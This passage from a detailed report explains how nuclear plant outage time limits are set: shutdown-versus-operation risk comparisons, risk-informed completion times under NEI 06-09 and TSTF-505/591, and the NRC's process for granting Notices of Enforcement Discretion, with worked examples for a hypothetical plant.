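Mankamo compared three policies. One kept the existing rules, another removed the limits, and the third extended the three-day allowance to cases with three or four trains out. The model covered each stage of a shutdown and the ways to recover a lost function. It included the chance that the shutdown itself would cut off the main route for removing heat or disconnect the plant from the grid. Each unit was large relative to the Finnish grid, so a disturbance at the plant could bring down the external power supply. The model's two undesired outcomes were core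 damage and a release of pressure from the containment.

The comparison depends mainly on the chance that the plant will need its damaged heat removal system. If operators shut down, that chance is 100 per cent. If they keep the reactor at power during an average repair of 12 hours, the chance is about 0.5 per cent, because the plant would need the system only if a fault or other event forced a shutdown in that time. An unplanned shutdown is harder on a plant than a planned one, but on these figures it would have to be about 200 times as dangerous before staying at power became the riskier choice.

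The advantage of staying at power shrinks as the repair takes longer. At the same rate of unplanned shutdowns, the chance of one during a 30-day repair would be roughly one in four. Decay heat also falls after a shutdown, so the remaining equipment has less heat to remove and the crew has longer to recover from a further failure. Risk therefore peaks at the start of a shutdown and then usually settles below its level at power. Shutting down is then the safer choice if the repair takes longer than a certain time. In some cases the risk after shutdown stays above the level at power, and no such time exists.

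For TVO, Mankamo concluded that shutting down was riskier than continuing to operate over the usual repair times of less than a day. This held even though the plant had installed a filtered containment vent in 1989, which gave it a last resort for removing decay heat and made losing the cooling trains less serious. It held partly because the auxiliary feedwater and emergency injection systems needed the same trains. When the report appeared in 1993, changes to the time limits and operating procedures were under way.

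This is good evidence that an immediate shutdown can be the worse choice, although it comes from one plant design and the plant's owner supported the development of the software. The owner had little production to gain, though, because multiple failures are so rare that the rule would hardly ever affect output. Mankamo's report extends the argument to multiple failures in the service water and residual heat removal systems of boiling-water reactors, and in the auxiliary feedwater, residual heat removal and component cooling water systems of pressurised-water reactors. It also mentions an emergency injection system that has lost its automatic start, because a plant in shutdown may still need injection if a pipe leaks or an operator misdirects water.

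The argument is weaker for equipment that a shutdown does not use. An open containment valve makes an accident at power more harmful, but it doesn't make cooling down harder. The main justification for that valve's completion time therefore has to be that the added risk is small.

If shutting down and continuing to operate both carry an unacceptably large risk, the NRC wants the licensee to look for ways to reduce it before asking for more time, even when the equipment out of service is a heat removal system. One measure Mankamo raises is testing or starting the heat removal pumps before leaving full power. If they fail, the crew can repair them while the turbine is still taking the heat away.

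### Turning the comparison into a time limit

*Risk-Informed Methodology for decision-making on Technical Specifications Allowed Outage Times* (Authén and Cederhorn, 2024) gives a formula for the crossing point. The Swedish nuclear regulator approved the method, and engineers have used it to revise the time limits throughout the specifications of a Swedish boiling-water reactor.

Their method gives a range. The upper limit assumes that the crew knows at the start how long the repair will take and at once chooses the safer option. It is the time at which the risk added at power equals the risk of shutting down, repairing in cold shutdown and restarting, plus a small tolerated increase:

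Upper limit = (tolerated increase + shutdown risk) ÷ added CDF at power

The lower limit assumes that the crew works until the time runs out and then shuts down if it has not finished. An unlucky crew incurs both risks, so the best limit is shorter. If repair times follow an exponential distribution, in which many repairs are short and a few are very long, the limit that minimises the total risk is:

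Lower limit = mean repair time × ln(shutdown risk ÷ (added CDF × mean repair time))

If the tolerated increase in risk alone would justify a longer time, the analyst uses the longer time. Authén and Cederhorn give the example of a tolerated increase of 1 per cent of a plant's safety goal, or 1 × 10⁻⁷ for a goal of 1 × 10⁻⁵ per year.

The hypothetical plant shows how the formulas behave. The added CDF is again 2 × 10⁻⁵ per year, and the mean repair takes 24 hours. The shutdown risk is the input that analysts know least well, so the table varies it:

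| Assumed shutdown risk | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.8 days | 2.6 days |
| 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.0 days | 9.1 days |
| 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.3 days | 75 days |

When the shutdown risk rises a hundredfold, the lower limit little more than doubles, while the upper limit rises from days to months. Authén and Cederhorn accept that the range can be broad and use it to find existing limits that are anomalous. In this example, a 72-hour limit would pass in the middle row but would look slightly long in the top row and short in the bottom row.

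Authén and Cederhorn consider it self-evident that a plant may not continue to operate when a barrier protection is missing altogether. But Mankamo considers it a "trivial conclusion" that a plant with no residual heat removal should stay at power, with as few disturbances as possible, until the crew has restored some capacity. Authén and Cederhorn also state that repair at power is always optimal when the risk per hour is higher in cold shutdown, so their own formulas support Mankamo here.

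A flat prohibition protects against errors in the risk model and against a licensee that trusts the model too readily. But when the missing equipment is for heat removal, a prohibition can require the crew to shut down, which is when the reactor needs that equipment. The standard specifications for Westinghouse reactors make an exception for this case. When all the auxiliary feedwater trains are inoperable, they suspend every requirement to change mode until the crew has restored one train, and they require that work to begin immediately.

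### Where the models are weakest

The NRC argues that uncertainties in a PRA have relatively little effect on calculations about completion times. A longer limit exposes the plant to the same kinds of accident for more time, so an error in the model, such as a frequency of grid failures that is 20 per cent too high, affects the cases before and after the change in much the same way.

This reasoning does not apply when comparing the risk of staying at power with the risk of shutting down, because the comparison uses two models with different errors. The NRC warns that the uncertainties on the two sides can differ. Authén and Cederhorn require all parts of the PRA to be highly and similarly realistic. Engineers often deal with doubt by making pessimistic assumptions, but pessimistic assumptions about the shutdown make continued operation look safer by comparison and lengthen the time limit.

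Data on transitions are also poor, because planned shutdowns with a degraded heat removal system are rare. A model of a shutdown has to represent each stage of cooling, the operators' actions and the time available before the core is uncovered. It may also need a higher frequency for events such as losing the grid or the main feedwater, which can be more common while the plant is changing state. Analysts use sensitivity studies, varying an uncertain input to see whether the answer changes. Mankamo reports extensive use of them.

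Fires, floods and earthquakes are harder to include. The TVO study left out fires and floods. The NRC expects an application to cover every type of hazard unless the licensee can show that one would not affect the decision. However, the tool for assessing day-to-day configurations may rely on a model of internal failures and treat external hazards qualitatively. How much an omission matters depends on the hazard. An earthquake strong enough to wreck both generators adds nothing to the risk of having one under repair, but a storm that only cuts off grid power adds a good deal.

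Human error also affects the calculation. Moving maintenance from a shutdown to full power can change who does the work and how operators respond to a fault. A very short time limit may lead to hasty repairs that leave the equipment less reliable. Mankamo takes this effect into account, although he found few data on it. By his reasoning, the total risk is high for very short limits, falls to a broad minimum as the limit lengthens, and then rises again, but nobody can locate the minimum precisely.

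Some errors come from using a model built for average conditions. A PRA may assume that operators can often repair a failed generator during an accident. If that generator is already disassembled, the analyst must remove this assumption. Software also discards cut sets below a cut-off frequency to keep the calculation manageable, but a cut set that was negligible with both generators available can matter when one is out of service. The NRC tells analysts to lower the cut-off and recalculate if the broken component appears mainly in cut sets near the cut-off.

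Mankamo's report estimates that PRA can help with only about one-third of the questions about modifying LCOs and surveillance requirements. For the rest, and as a check on the calculations, Authén and Cederhorn sort failures into five classes. These range from failures with a negligible effect, which have no time limit, to failures with an unacceptable effect, which require shutdown within 24 hours. For the main systems that prevent core damage, a failure that leaves twice the needed capacity suggests a limit of 30 days or more. If only the needed capacity remains, the limit is three days at most. A panel of experts then sets the final limit by weighing the class, the calculated range and the practicalities of the repair.

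## Time limits recalculated for the plant's actual condition

An expert panel that sets a 72-hour limit for a diesel generator cannot know what else will be out of service when the generator breaks. A risk-informed completion time (RICT) is a limit the licensee calculates after the failure, from the plant's actual condition.

The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, published the method in November 2006 in a guide called NEI 06-09. The NRC accepted the guide, with conditions, in May 2007. TSTF-505, a traveler from the Technical Specifications Task Force, turns the method into licence text that a plant can adopt. The NRC's *Final Revised Model Safety Evaluation*, a 2018 template that staff complete for each plant, contains that text and the numbers it is based on.

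### From the failure to the new limit

The programme leaves the ordinary completion time in the licence, where engineers call it the front stop. A plant that adopts the programme adds an alternative beside each eligible time. In the NRC's worked example, the crew must restore a broken subsystem within seven days or within a RICT. The procedure has six steps:

1. A senior operator declares the equipment inoperable, and the seven days begin. If the crew finishes in time, it needs no RICT.
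2. If the repair will take longer, the licensee enters everything that is out of service into a version of its PRA built for daily use. This includes equipment with no safety classification if its loss could affect the result.
3. The licensee works out how long the plant could stay in that condition before the added probability of core damage reached 1 × 10⁻⁵ (one in 100,000) or the added probability of a large early release reached 1 × 10⁻⁶. The RICT is the shorter of these two times, up to a maximum of 30 days. It counts from the original declaration, so it includes the first seven days.
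4. When the added risk passes one-tenth of either limit, the licensee must take risk-management actions, such as postponing other work or speeding up the repair. If it expects planned work to pass that point, it must act at the earliest appropriate time.
5. If the plant's condition changes, the licensee recalculates. It must have the new figure before it makes a planned change. After an unexpected failure it has 12 hours, or the ordinary completion time if that is shorter. It need not recalculate if the change lowers the risk.
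6. If the RICT runs out, or a recalculation shows that it already has, the normal shutdown begins.

Licensees may use risk-informed completion times at power and during startup. To use them in lower modes, a licensee must show that its probabilistic risk assessment covers those modes or that the risk in them is no higher than the risk calculated at power.

NEI 06-09 also limits the risk at any one moment and the risk that builds up over the years:

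| What the limit applies to | Core damage | Large early release |
|---|---|---|
| Added probability at which a RICT ends | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Added probability at which risk-management actions begin | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Frequency above which a licensee may not enter a condition voluntarily | 1 × 10⁻³ per year | 1 × 10⁻⁴ per year |
| Average yearly increase from using the programme | 1 × 10⁻⁵ per year | 1 × 10⁻⁶ per year |
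| Plant's total frequency | 1 × 10⁻⁴ per year | 1 × 10⁻⁵ per year |

The limit for a single RICT is ten times what the NRC treats as small when approving a permanent change to a completion time. The limit equals the guideline for a one-time extension with effective compensatory measures.

*Risk-Managed Technical Specifications (RMTS) Guidelines* (2004), the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) forerunner of NEI 06-09, gives two reasons for the 30-day maximum, which was not derived from a risk calculation. Some ordinary completion times were already as long as 30 days, and many plants would need up to that long for some complex repairs and the tests that follow. EPRI judged the figure prudent and compared it with a 90-day criterion in the NRC's rule on design changes.

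If the crew is still checking whether other equipment shares a fault when the ordinary completion time ends, the licensee can raise the failure probability of the remaining equipment in the calculation. Alternatively, it can leave the calculation unchanged and take extra steps to protect the equipment that does the same job and, where practicable, to reduce the likelihood of events that would require that equipment. In comments on an August 2005 draft of the industry guide, NRC staff had taken the stricter position that the calculation itself should account for the possible shared fault. Under the final text, a RICT can be based on a calculation that leaves out this possibility, as long as the licensee addresses it in another way.

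### Two cases in numbers

The formula for the added probability of core damage, turned round, gives the time limit:

RICT in days = 365 × 10⁻⁵ ÷ added CDF per year, up to 30 days

In the hypothetical plant with two diesel generators, planned work on one generator adds 2 × 10⁻⁵ per year to the CDF. Suppose that on a worse day, with other equipment also out, the increase is 4 × 10⁻⁴ per year. Both examples leave out large early releases, which could shorten the time limit.

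| | Added CDF of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per year | Added CDF of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per year |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-management actions begin | after 18 days | after 22 hours |
| Added probability reaches 1 × 10⁻⁵ | after 183 days | after 9.1 days |
| RICT | 30 days | 9.1 days |
| Added probability when the RICT ends | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |

The 30-day maximum sets the limit whenever the added CDF is below about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ per year. The hypothetical plant's added CDF is about that high when one generator has broken down and the other may share its fault. The licensee would still get 30 days, but it would have to start risk-management actions after 3 days instead of 18.

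Suppose that one generator has been out for five days at the lower figure when an emergency feedwater pump fails, and the added CDF rises to 4 × 10⁻⁴ per year. The first five days have used less than 3 per cent of the permitted risk. At the new rate, the remainder will be used up in just under nine days, so the generator's deadline moves from day 30 to about day 14. The pump has its own completion time. For up to 12 hours after the pump fails, the licensee may still be working to the old deadline.

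The yearly limit restrains repeated use and counts only the time beyond the ordinary completion time. If the ordinary limit is 72 hours, a 9.1-day outage at the higher figure uses about two-thirds of a year's allowance, so a plant could not average two such outages a year. The licensee checks this total only periodically, so it can find overuse this way, but the check does not stop any particular RICT.

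### When a whole safety function is lost

Revision 1 of TSTF-505, which the NRC made available in March 2012, went further than the current version by including RICTs for conditions in which every train of a required system was inoperable. In its worked example, a plant with two inoperable subsystems had one hour, or a RICT, to restore them, provided that nobody had disabled the second subsystem on purpose.

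Based on the risk calculation alone, such a RICT can be long. With both diesel generators out, the hypothetical plant has an added CDF of 2 × 10⁻³ per year and takes about 44 hours to reach the risk limit, while the standard specifications allow two hours.

The argument for permitting this is that inoperable equipment may still be useful. Two generators that start slightly too slowly count as inoperable, but either could power the plant in many accidents, and a PRA can take that into account. In that case, a forced shutdown would add risk because of a fault that hardly affects safety.

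The NRC objects on defence-in-depth grounds. With one of two trains out, the plant can still perform the safety function if nothing else fails. A long RICT with both trains out would depend on the risk model, and no operable train would be available to perform the function if the model were wrong.

The dispute surfaced when NRC staff reviewed applications from individual plants. According to the NRC's *Draft Revised Model Safety Evaluation for Traveler TSTF-505* (2018), the staff found that the traveler did not properly reflect the precautions and limitations attached to NEI 06-09. On 15 November 2016, while several applications were under review, they suspended their approval of Revision 1 of the traveler.

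The two sides met a month later. In a 2017 draft reply, the Technical Specifications Task Force's *Response to NRC Questions on TSTF-505-A*, the industry proposed that new applicants leave out the disputed conditions, in which all trains were inoperable. The industry would pursue those conditions in a companion traveler. For Westinghouse plants, the draft listed nearly 70 entries to omit, some for other reasons. The list included the loss of all emergency feedwater, all component cooling water or both diesel generators. The task force expected the remaining changes to provide most of the programme's benefit. Southern Nuclear, the licensee of the Vogtle plant in Georgia, told the task force that it would proceed with its existing application, including limited RICTs for lost functions.

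NRC staff then drafted a second revision that followed this approach, and the task force submitted it in July 2018. A licensee that adopts Revision 2 may not use a RICT if a system can no longer perform its safety function. Where a condition covers "one or more" inoperable trains, a note rules out a RICT when all of them are inoperable. For some other conditions, each licensee must show that no safety function is lost and that the plant's PRA models the condition properly.

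The ban also applies partway through a RICT. If generator B fails on day 10 of a 30-day RICT for generator A, the RICT no longer applies. A's ordinary 72 hours ended a week earlier, so the shutdown period starts at once. A licensee that works beyond the front stop therefore loses the two hours it would otherwise have had to restore one of the generators.

The plant's safety analysis determines whether a function counts as reduced or lost. The standard text still offers a RICT when both circuits from the grid are out, because several accident analyses assume that grid power has already failed and rely on the diesel generators. A plant with no grid connection and two working generators can therefore use a RICT, while a plant with a working grid connection and two slow generators cannot, whatever relative risk its PRA shows. The settlement accepted some inaccuracy in such cases in exchange for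 a rule that does not depend on the model. A licensee denied a RICT by this rule must repair one train quickly, shut down, or ask the NRC for an emergency amendment or a NOED.

### New modelling methods after TSTF-591

Because the time limit is calculated from the PRA, anyone who can change the PRA has some control over the limit. Under TSTF-505, a licensee had to use methods that the NRC had approved for the programme or for general use, and needed prior approval for any other method.

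TSTF-591, which the NRC approved in September 2023, relaxes this requirement for newly developed methods. The Technical Specifications Task Force's *Correction of TSTF-591, Revision 0* (2024) includes the approved text and the NRC's evaluation. Independent experts must first review the method under a process the NRC has endorsed. If they judge it technically unacceptable, or if a significant finding about the method itself remains open, the licensee needs NRC approval to use it. Otherwise, the licensee sends the NRC a report before first using the method to calculate a RICT. The NRC's *Draft Model Safety Evaluation* for plants adopting the change confirms that the licensee need not wait for the staff to act on the report.

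A licensee may, however, leave open a finding about how its plant has applied a method if it assesses the effect on its RICTs, for example by varying the doubtful input, and explains in the report how it dealt with the finding.

The traveler tightened a different part of the programme by requiring the licence to list each group of hazards that a RICT calculation covers and how the licensee assesses it. A plant might use full models for internal failures, floods and fires, and a fixed penalty for earthquakes. The licensee needs NRC approval before changing any of these methods, so it could not replace the earthquake penalty with a more favourable calculation just by sending a report.

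Each plant needs a licence amendment to adopt TSTF-591. At plants that adopt it, peer review replaces some of the NRC's advance review of methods. The report gives NRC staff a chance to object, but the licensee can start using the method before they read it.

### Adoption, use and inspection

By the end of September 2025, the industry had applied to adopt the programme for 71 reactor units. The NRC had approved 65 and was reviewing the other six, according to its *Semiannual Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties*, sent to Congress in March 2026. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* counts 95 reactors under NRC oversight, including Palisades in Michigan, which had not yet restarted. About two-thirds of US reactors therefore have approval, and approving the other six would raise the share to about three-quarters.

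The reports to Congress count applications and approvals, but they do not show how often licensees use RICTs or how long their repairs take. Each plant must have much of this information, because it has to assess periodically how much risk it has added by running beyond the front stop. EPRI supported the programme and predicted in 2004, before it started, that RICTs would rarely exceed about two weeks in practice, but approval counts cannot confirm that.

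Inspectors check RICTs as part of their routine work on maintenance risk. The NRC's *Maintenance Risk Assessments and Emergent Work Control* (2026), issued in May and effective in September, requires them to verify that licensees carry out suitable risk assessments and risk-management actions, including the use of RICTs where a plant has them. In two of each year's samples, they should look more deeply at how the licensee keeps its PRA in line with the plant. The procedure requires at least 12 samples a year at a site with two reactors and budgets 75 to 125 hours for the work. In separate guidance, the NRC asks inspectors to consider RICTs and other risk-informed programmes when they choose what to examine.

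The 12 samples cover maintenance risk assessments of every kind, so they do not show how many RICTs inspectors have checked or how many contained errors. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the NRC placed 90 of the 95 reactors in its highest performance category for 2025, but those grades reflect safety and security across the whole plant, so they do not show this either.

### Whether licensees should calculate their own limits

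Supporters of RICTs argue that the limits vary with the risk. The limit for a broken generator might be 30 days in one plant condition and nine days in another, whereas a fixed limit would be 72 hours in both. Operators can also use the calculation to see which remaining equipment matters most and decide what to protect and what to repair first. EPRI expected the programme to reduce risk by helping plants prioritise maintenance and avoid unnecessary mode changes.

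However, the risk calculation can lengthen the time limit but does not by itself shorten it, because the programme is optional and the ordinary completion time remains available. A plant with an ordinary limit of seven days and an added CDF of 8 × 10⁻⁴ per year would reach the risk limit in about four and a half days, but its licence would still allow all seven. The licensee would still have to manage the added risk under 10 CFR 50.65(a)(4).

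RICTs should also reduce the number of emergency requests. A licensee that needs five days for a repair with a 72-hour limit can stay within its licence, and its engineers need not prepare a case for an amendment or a NOED as the deadline approaches. The drawback is that NRC staff no longer examine the particular failure before the extra time begins. They review the programme in advance and a sample of its uses afterwards.

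A licensee loses revenue whenever its reactor is shut down, so critics can object to letting it calculate how long the reactor may keep running. But the licensee cannot change the 30-day maximum, the risk limits or the ban on RICTs for lost functions, and its modelling methods need either NRC approval or independent review. These constraints do less to prevent favourable judgements about the details of one repair, such as whether a partly working pump counts as functional in the PRA. Detecting such judgements depends on the inspection samples.

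The accuracy of a RICT also depends on the accuracy of the plant's PRA. The NRC's argument that errors in a PRA matter little to completion times is weaker here, because the added CDF directly sets the time limit. If the hypothetical plant's model underestimates the frequency of grid failures by half, it also underestimates the added CDF by half, and the calculated time doubles.

The 30-day maximum protects against some errors of this kind. With a calculated added CDF of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per year, the true figure could be six times as high before a 30-day outage exceeded the risk limit. At 4 × 10⁻⁴ per year, the calculated limit is nine days, so the 30-day maximum gives no protection. If the true figure were twice as high, a plant that used all nine days would incur twice the permitted risk. The licensee must have risk-management actions in place for more than eight of those days, and any actions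 left out of the calculation provide some margin, though nobody has quantified it.

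## How a Notice of Enforcement Discretion is requested, judged and ended

A licensee that cannot finish a repair in time, and cannot calculate a longer limit under its licence, can ask the NRC for a Notice of Enforcement Discretion (NOED). NRC staff handle the request under Appendix F of the agency's enforcement manual, dated 26 December 2023, which replaced a procedure from 2013. The manual is internal guidance, not regulation, and an enforcement action remains valid even if staff departed from it, according to the NRC's web page *Enforcement Guidance*.

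Appendix F applies to commercial power reactors, whether they are running, starting up or shut down. It excludes plants under special NRC oversight during a long shutdown and plants whose owners have permanently removed the fuel from the reactor vessel. The NRC does not expect to issue NOEDs often, according to its *More About Notices of Enforcement Discretion*.

### When a licensee may ask

Staff consider a request only if there is too little time for a licence amendment or another licensing process. Obeying the licence must also involve at least one of the following:

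- a potentially unnecessary transient (an abrupt change in the plant's state) that could challenge safety systems
- a potentially unnecessary shutdown or cut in power, with no matching benefit to health and safety
- a test, inspection or realignment of equipment that may not suit the plant's condition
- a potentially unnecessary delay in starting up, again with no matching benefit
- a possible shutdown during severe weather or another natural event that could make a weakened grid worse.

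The NRC defines an unnecessary transient broadly enough to include taking a plant from full power to shutdown and back again. Almost any forced shutdown could therefore meet these conditions. The list of excluded uses is more restrictive. Staff should not use a NOED:

- to allow planned maintenance or the troubleshooting of maintenance problems
- after the licensee has already violated its licence
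- after the NRC has refused a change to the specifications for the same problem on technical grounds
- to let a plant operate beyond a safety limit
- for matters concerning the personal licences of reactor operators
- to excuse a breach of NRC regulations, as opposed to a licence condition.

The maintenance exclusion has an exception for work that uncovers a fault. A plant may have grounds for a request if a crew overhauling a diesel generator finds a cracked part, but not if a routine overhaul simply takes too long.

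The guidance is less clear about problems that the licensee could have foreseen. The NRC will grant a NOED only if the licensee could not reasonably have avoided the situation. Yet it tells staff not to rule out a NOED solely because the licensee had prior knowledge it could have used to prevent the problem. So staff have to judge how much the licensee knew and whether it tried to get an amendment while there was still time.

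### Why the NRC prefers a licence amendment

An amendment changes the requirement, so a plant that follows the new version complies with its licence. Under a NOED the requirement stays the same, and the licensee breaks it with the NRC's knowledge. The public also has less opportunity to comment on a NOED than on an ordinary amendment, for which the NRC normally publishes a notice and allows 30 days for comments before it decides. Two faster amendment procedures, both in 10 CFR 50.91, shorten or remove this notice and comment period.

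| Route | Does the licence change? | When the public learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amendment | Yes | Before the decision, with 30 days to comment |
| Exigent amendment | Yes | Before the decision, at shorter notice |
| Emergency amendment | Yes | After the NRC has issued it |
| NOED | No | After the decision, when the NRC posts its letter |

The NRC can issue an exigent amendment when it must act quickly but has time for some notice. It can issue an emergency amendment when a delay would force a plant to shut down or cut power, or would stop it from restarting or raising power. If a licensee creates the urgency by applying late, the NRC will insist on the normal notice and comment period.

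Staff can also combine the two routes by granting a short NOED while they process an amendment. The NOED does not guarantee that they will approve the amendment. If the reviewers need more time, the NRC can extend the NOED before it expires. If it expires before the amendment is granted, the licensee must follow the existing specifications.

A licensee with a programme for risk-informed completion times (RICTs) should generally have time to apply for an amendment before a RICT runs out, and the NRC expects only exceptionally rare circumstances to justify a NOED instead.

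### What the licensee must show

The licensee has the burden of proof. In its oral request and again in writing, it must:

1. explain why a licensing process is not appropriate and why it could not reasonably have avoided the need for a NOED, including what it did about any earlier instances
2. identify the requirement it will violate, when the problem began and when the completion time ends
3. show that it understands the cause well and has checked whether other equipment shares the fault
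4. evaluate the safety and security concerns, including other equipment out of service, power supplies and the weather forecast
5. give a timeline for the repair and the tests that follow, with a high likelihood of finishing within the period requested
6. describe compensatory measures that make an accident less likely, protect the redundant trains or help operators respond
7. demonstrate that the added radiological risk is no more than minimal
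8. confirm that the plant's own safety review body has approved the request and that a written version will follow.

The staff checklist turns each item into a yes-or-no question, and a single "no" means that staff should deny the request.

Two of the criteria do not match other parts of Appendix F. One is criterion 3, under which the licensee must show that the cause is "well understood". Under the guidance on risk, a likely cause is enough, because there is no time for a formal investigation. If one pump fails, for example, the licensee may have to convince the staff that the remaining pump is sound before it knows for certain why the first one failed.

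The other mismatch concerns how long a requested NOED can be before the licensee must give extra justification. Criterion 5 sets the threshold at 72 hours, but the entry conditions, the introduction to the criteria and the staff checklist set it at five days. Under criterion 5, but not the checklist, a licensee that asks for four days must explain why the NRC could not process an amendment instead. The difference matters less because criterion 1 calls for a similar explanation whatever the length. The NRC also describes these periods as guidelines, and staff decide how long a NOED lasts.

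### How much added risk is acceptable

For criterion 7, a licensee can compare its calculated risk with two guideline values. The value for the added probability of core damage (ICCDP) is 5 × 10⁻⁷, or one in two million. For a large early release (ICLERP), it is 5 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 20 million. The NRC states that these values "are not pass-fail criteria". Staff can refuse a request that meets them, and a licensee may make a defensible qualitative case instead of a numerical one.

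The licensee uses the usual ICCDP formula, but with inputs that describe the plant as it is that day. The baseline assumes that no equipment is out for testing or maintenance, and the degraded case removes everything that will actually be out of service. The licensee multiplies the difference in core damage frequency by the length of the NOED. Unlike a RICT calculation, this leaves out the risk already accumulated during the ordinary completion time.

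The ICCDP guide is one-twentieth of the limit for a RICT. If one of the hypothetical plant's two diesel generators were out and the other were known to be sound, a NOED could last about nine days before reaching the guide, but only about 36 hours if the two might share a fault. Ruling out a shared fault can therefore matter more to a request than any compensatory measure.

The NRC summarises its standard as "no net increase" in radiological risk, although the calculation permits a small increase. The NRC defines the phrase to mean that, with compensatory measures in place, the risk stays within the level acceptable during routine maintenance. The ICCDP guideline is half the one-in-a-million figure that the industry's maintenance guide, NUMARC 93-01, uses for normal work controls.

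Like other ICCDP calculations, this one leaves out the risk of shutting down. A licensee may add supporting results from a shutdown model but does not have to, so a request can satisfy the guides without evidence that shutting down would be more dangerous than continuing to run.

Besides the totals, the licensee must describe the accident sequences that contribute most to the risk and how its calculation treats compensatory measures. It must also consider fires, floods, earthquakes and high winds. NRC staff make their own assessment and treat the licensee's as one input. A senior reactor analyst in the regional office and a risk analyst at headquarters do this work together, as far as time permits, and explain to managers any difference between their results.

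### The call and the decision

Most requests begin with an informal conversation between the licensee and NRC staff. If the formal call is likely to fall outside business hours, the licensee should hold a preliminary call earlier in the day and normally supply a written draft. The NRC can then tell the licensee what information to provide. If the crew finishes the repair in the meantime, the process ends and neither side has to document it further.

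The licensee makes the formal request in a conference call, if possible on a recorded line at the NRC's operations centre. Anyone who wants a copy of the recording must apply under the Freedom of Information Act. From the region, the call should include the regional administrator or a delegate, the branch chief responsible for the plant, the senior reactor analyst and the senior resident inspector, who is based at the plant. From headquarters, it should include a licensing director and branch chief, the plant's project manager, a risk analyst and the person responsible for the NOED process. If someone is missing and nobody can stand in, the regional administrator decides whether to go ahead.

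NRC staff should check the licensee's claims as far as they can, by inspecting equipment or reading plant records. The regional administrator can delegate the decision to a few senior regional managers. Before granting a NOED, the region needs the agreement of managers in the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation at headquarters.

The licensee must obey its licence while NRC staff consider the request. If the completion time ends before they decide, the licensee must begin the required shutdown, but it can keep arguing its case while operators lower the power. A late or incomplete request therefore works against the licensee, and staff do not have to approve it just because time is short.

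When approving a request, the regional administrator specifies which requirement the NRC will not enforce and for how long. The approval depends on the information the licensee gave, and the licensee must report any change in that information. When refusing a request, the regional administrator must identify which criteria the licensee did not meet.

### Written records, early termination and enforcement

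The licensee must send its formal written request within two working days, even if the NRC has already denied the NOED. The NRC replies by letter within two more working days. The letter records when the licensee first raised the problem, when the NRC decided, which criteria the licensee met and which senior staff took part. NRC staff also check that the written request matches what the licensee said on the call. The NRC publishes both the request and its own letter, whether it grants or denies the NOED.

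A NOED normally ends when the crew restores the equipment or the period runs out. The NRC may also end a NOED early for any reason, and must do so if later information no longer supports the NOED. A regional manager tells the licensee orally that the NOED has ended, and the licensee must return to the required actions in its specifications. Within six hours, the licensee must tell the NRC how it will bring the plant back into compliance.

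Running past the completion time is still a violation, even if the licensee does everything it promised. The NRC has only agreed not to take enforcement action for it, and the licensee must still make any required report of the event.

The agreement does not cover whatever caused the problem. After granting a NOED, the NRC inspects the event and may open a formal item to find out whether poor performance led to it. The agency normally takes enforcement action for any underlying violation, such as neglected maintenance that caused a pump to fail, partly to discourage licensees from relying on NOEDs.

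Staff also discuss with the licensee whether the specification needs to change, for instance because its completion time is shorter than the current standard. The licensee can decline to apply for a change, but if the same problem returns, staff may consider that decision under criterion 1.

### Severe weather and emergencies on the grid

The ordinary test concerns radiological risk, but during a heatwave or a deep freeze, shutting down a large power station could also cause blackouts that endanger people. The NRC can therefore issue a severe-weather NOED if a government body or another responsible organisation, such as a regional power authority, has determined that problems delivering power amount to an emergency.

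Staff then weigh the harm to the public if the plant stops against the radiological and other hazards if it keeps running. This judgement is qualitative, and the effect on public safety and the environment must be acceptable. The licensee must give the name and telephone number of the official who declared the emergency, so that staff can verify it. The licensee must also describe what others have done to relieve the grid, such as buying power or cutting supplies to industrial customers with interruptible contracts, and report the effects on access to the site and on the body of water that cools the plant. The written request is due within three hours instead of two working days, and the NRC's commissioners must be told of the decision.

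Appendix F is unclear about how this balancing test fits with the eight ordinary criteria. The main text requires the licensee only to "address" them, but the checklist requires the request to meet all eight before staff consider the emergency. Under the checklist, staff would therefore apply the balancing test only to licensees that had already shown a minimal increase in radiological risk (criterion 7), and those licensees would hardly need it. To use the test for a real trade-off, staff would have to rely on the main text.

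### What changed in 2026

The Enforcement Policy is the Commission's statement of the principles that Appendix F puts into practice. The NRC (2026) published a revised policy that took effect on 27 February 2026. Dorman (2024), in *Proposed Revisions to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Enforcement Policy*, had asked the commissioners to approve the revision two years earlier, on behalf of the staff. The Federal Register summary of the changes does not mention NOEDs. The version that the NRC's chairman voted to approve, attached to Wright's *Proposed Revisions to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Enforcement Policy*, contains several changes to the section on them:

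| | Previous policy | Version approved by Wright |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities covered | Power reactors and gaseous diffusion plants, which enrich uranium | Power reactors and non-power production or utilisation facilities, such as research reactors |
| Decommissioning | Not mentioned | Covers power reactors until all the fuel has left the spent fuel pool for dry storage |
| When discretion may apply | An unnecessary transient, an imprudent test or realignment, or an unnecessary startup delay | An activity that might be imprudent or might have an unnecessary impact |
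| Telling the commissioners about a severe-weather NOED | Expeditiously | Immediately |

The law firm Morgan Lewis' *SECY-24-0009 Explained* (2025) also identifies the extension to non-power facilities as the main change to NOEDs. For power reactors, the new description of when discretion may apply could matter more, because "unnecessary impact" is broader than "unnecessary plant transient". The safeguards are essentially unchanged from the NRC's previous policy. Staff must still be clearly satisfied that a NOED is consistent with protecting the public, and the agency will still normally act on the underlying violations.

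The NRC then updated the NOED guidance in Part I of its enforcement manual on 27 July 2026. The *Enforcement Manual Change Notice* (2026) lists changes including a clarification for plants in decommissioning, but no change to Appendix F. The policy text that Wright approved still refers readers to Appendix F, so the appendix's December 2023 edition appears to remain in force. That edition is now narrower than the policy, because it does not cover non-power facilities and excludes plants that have permanently removed the fuel from the reactor vessel.

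### The Millstone 3 draft of January 2026

Dominion Energy's draft request for unit 3 of the Millstone plant in Connecticut, written before these changes, answers the eight criteria in turn (Ludwig, 2026, *M3 NOED for TS 3.7.1.2*). The company emailed it to the NRC at 5.34 p.m. on 1 January 2026, about 19 hours before the completion time ended.

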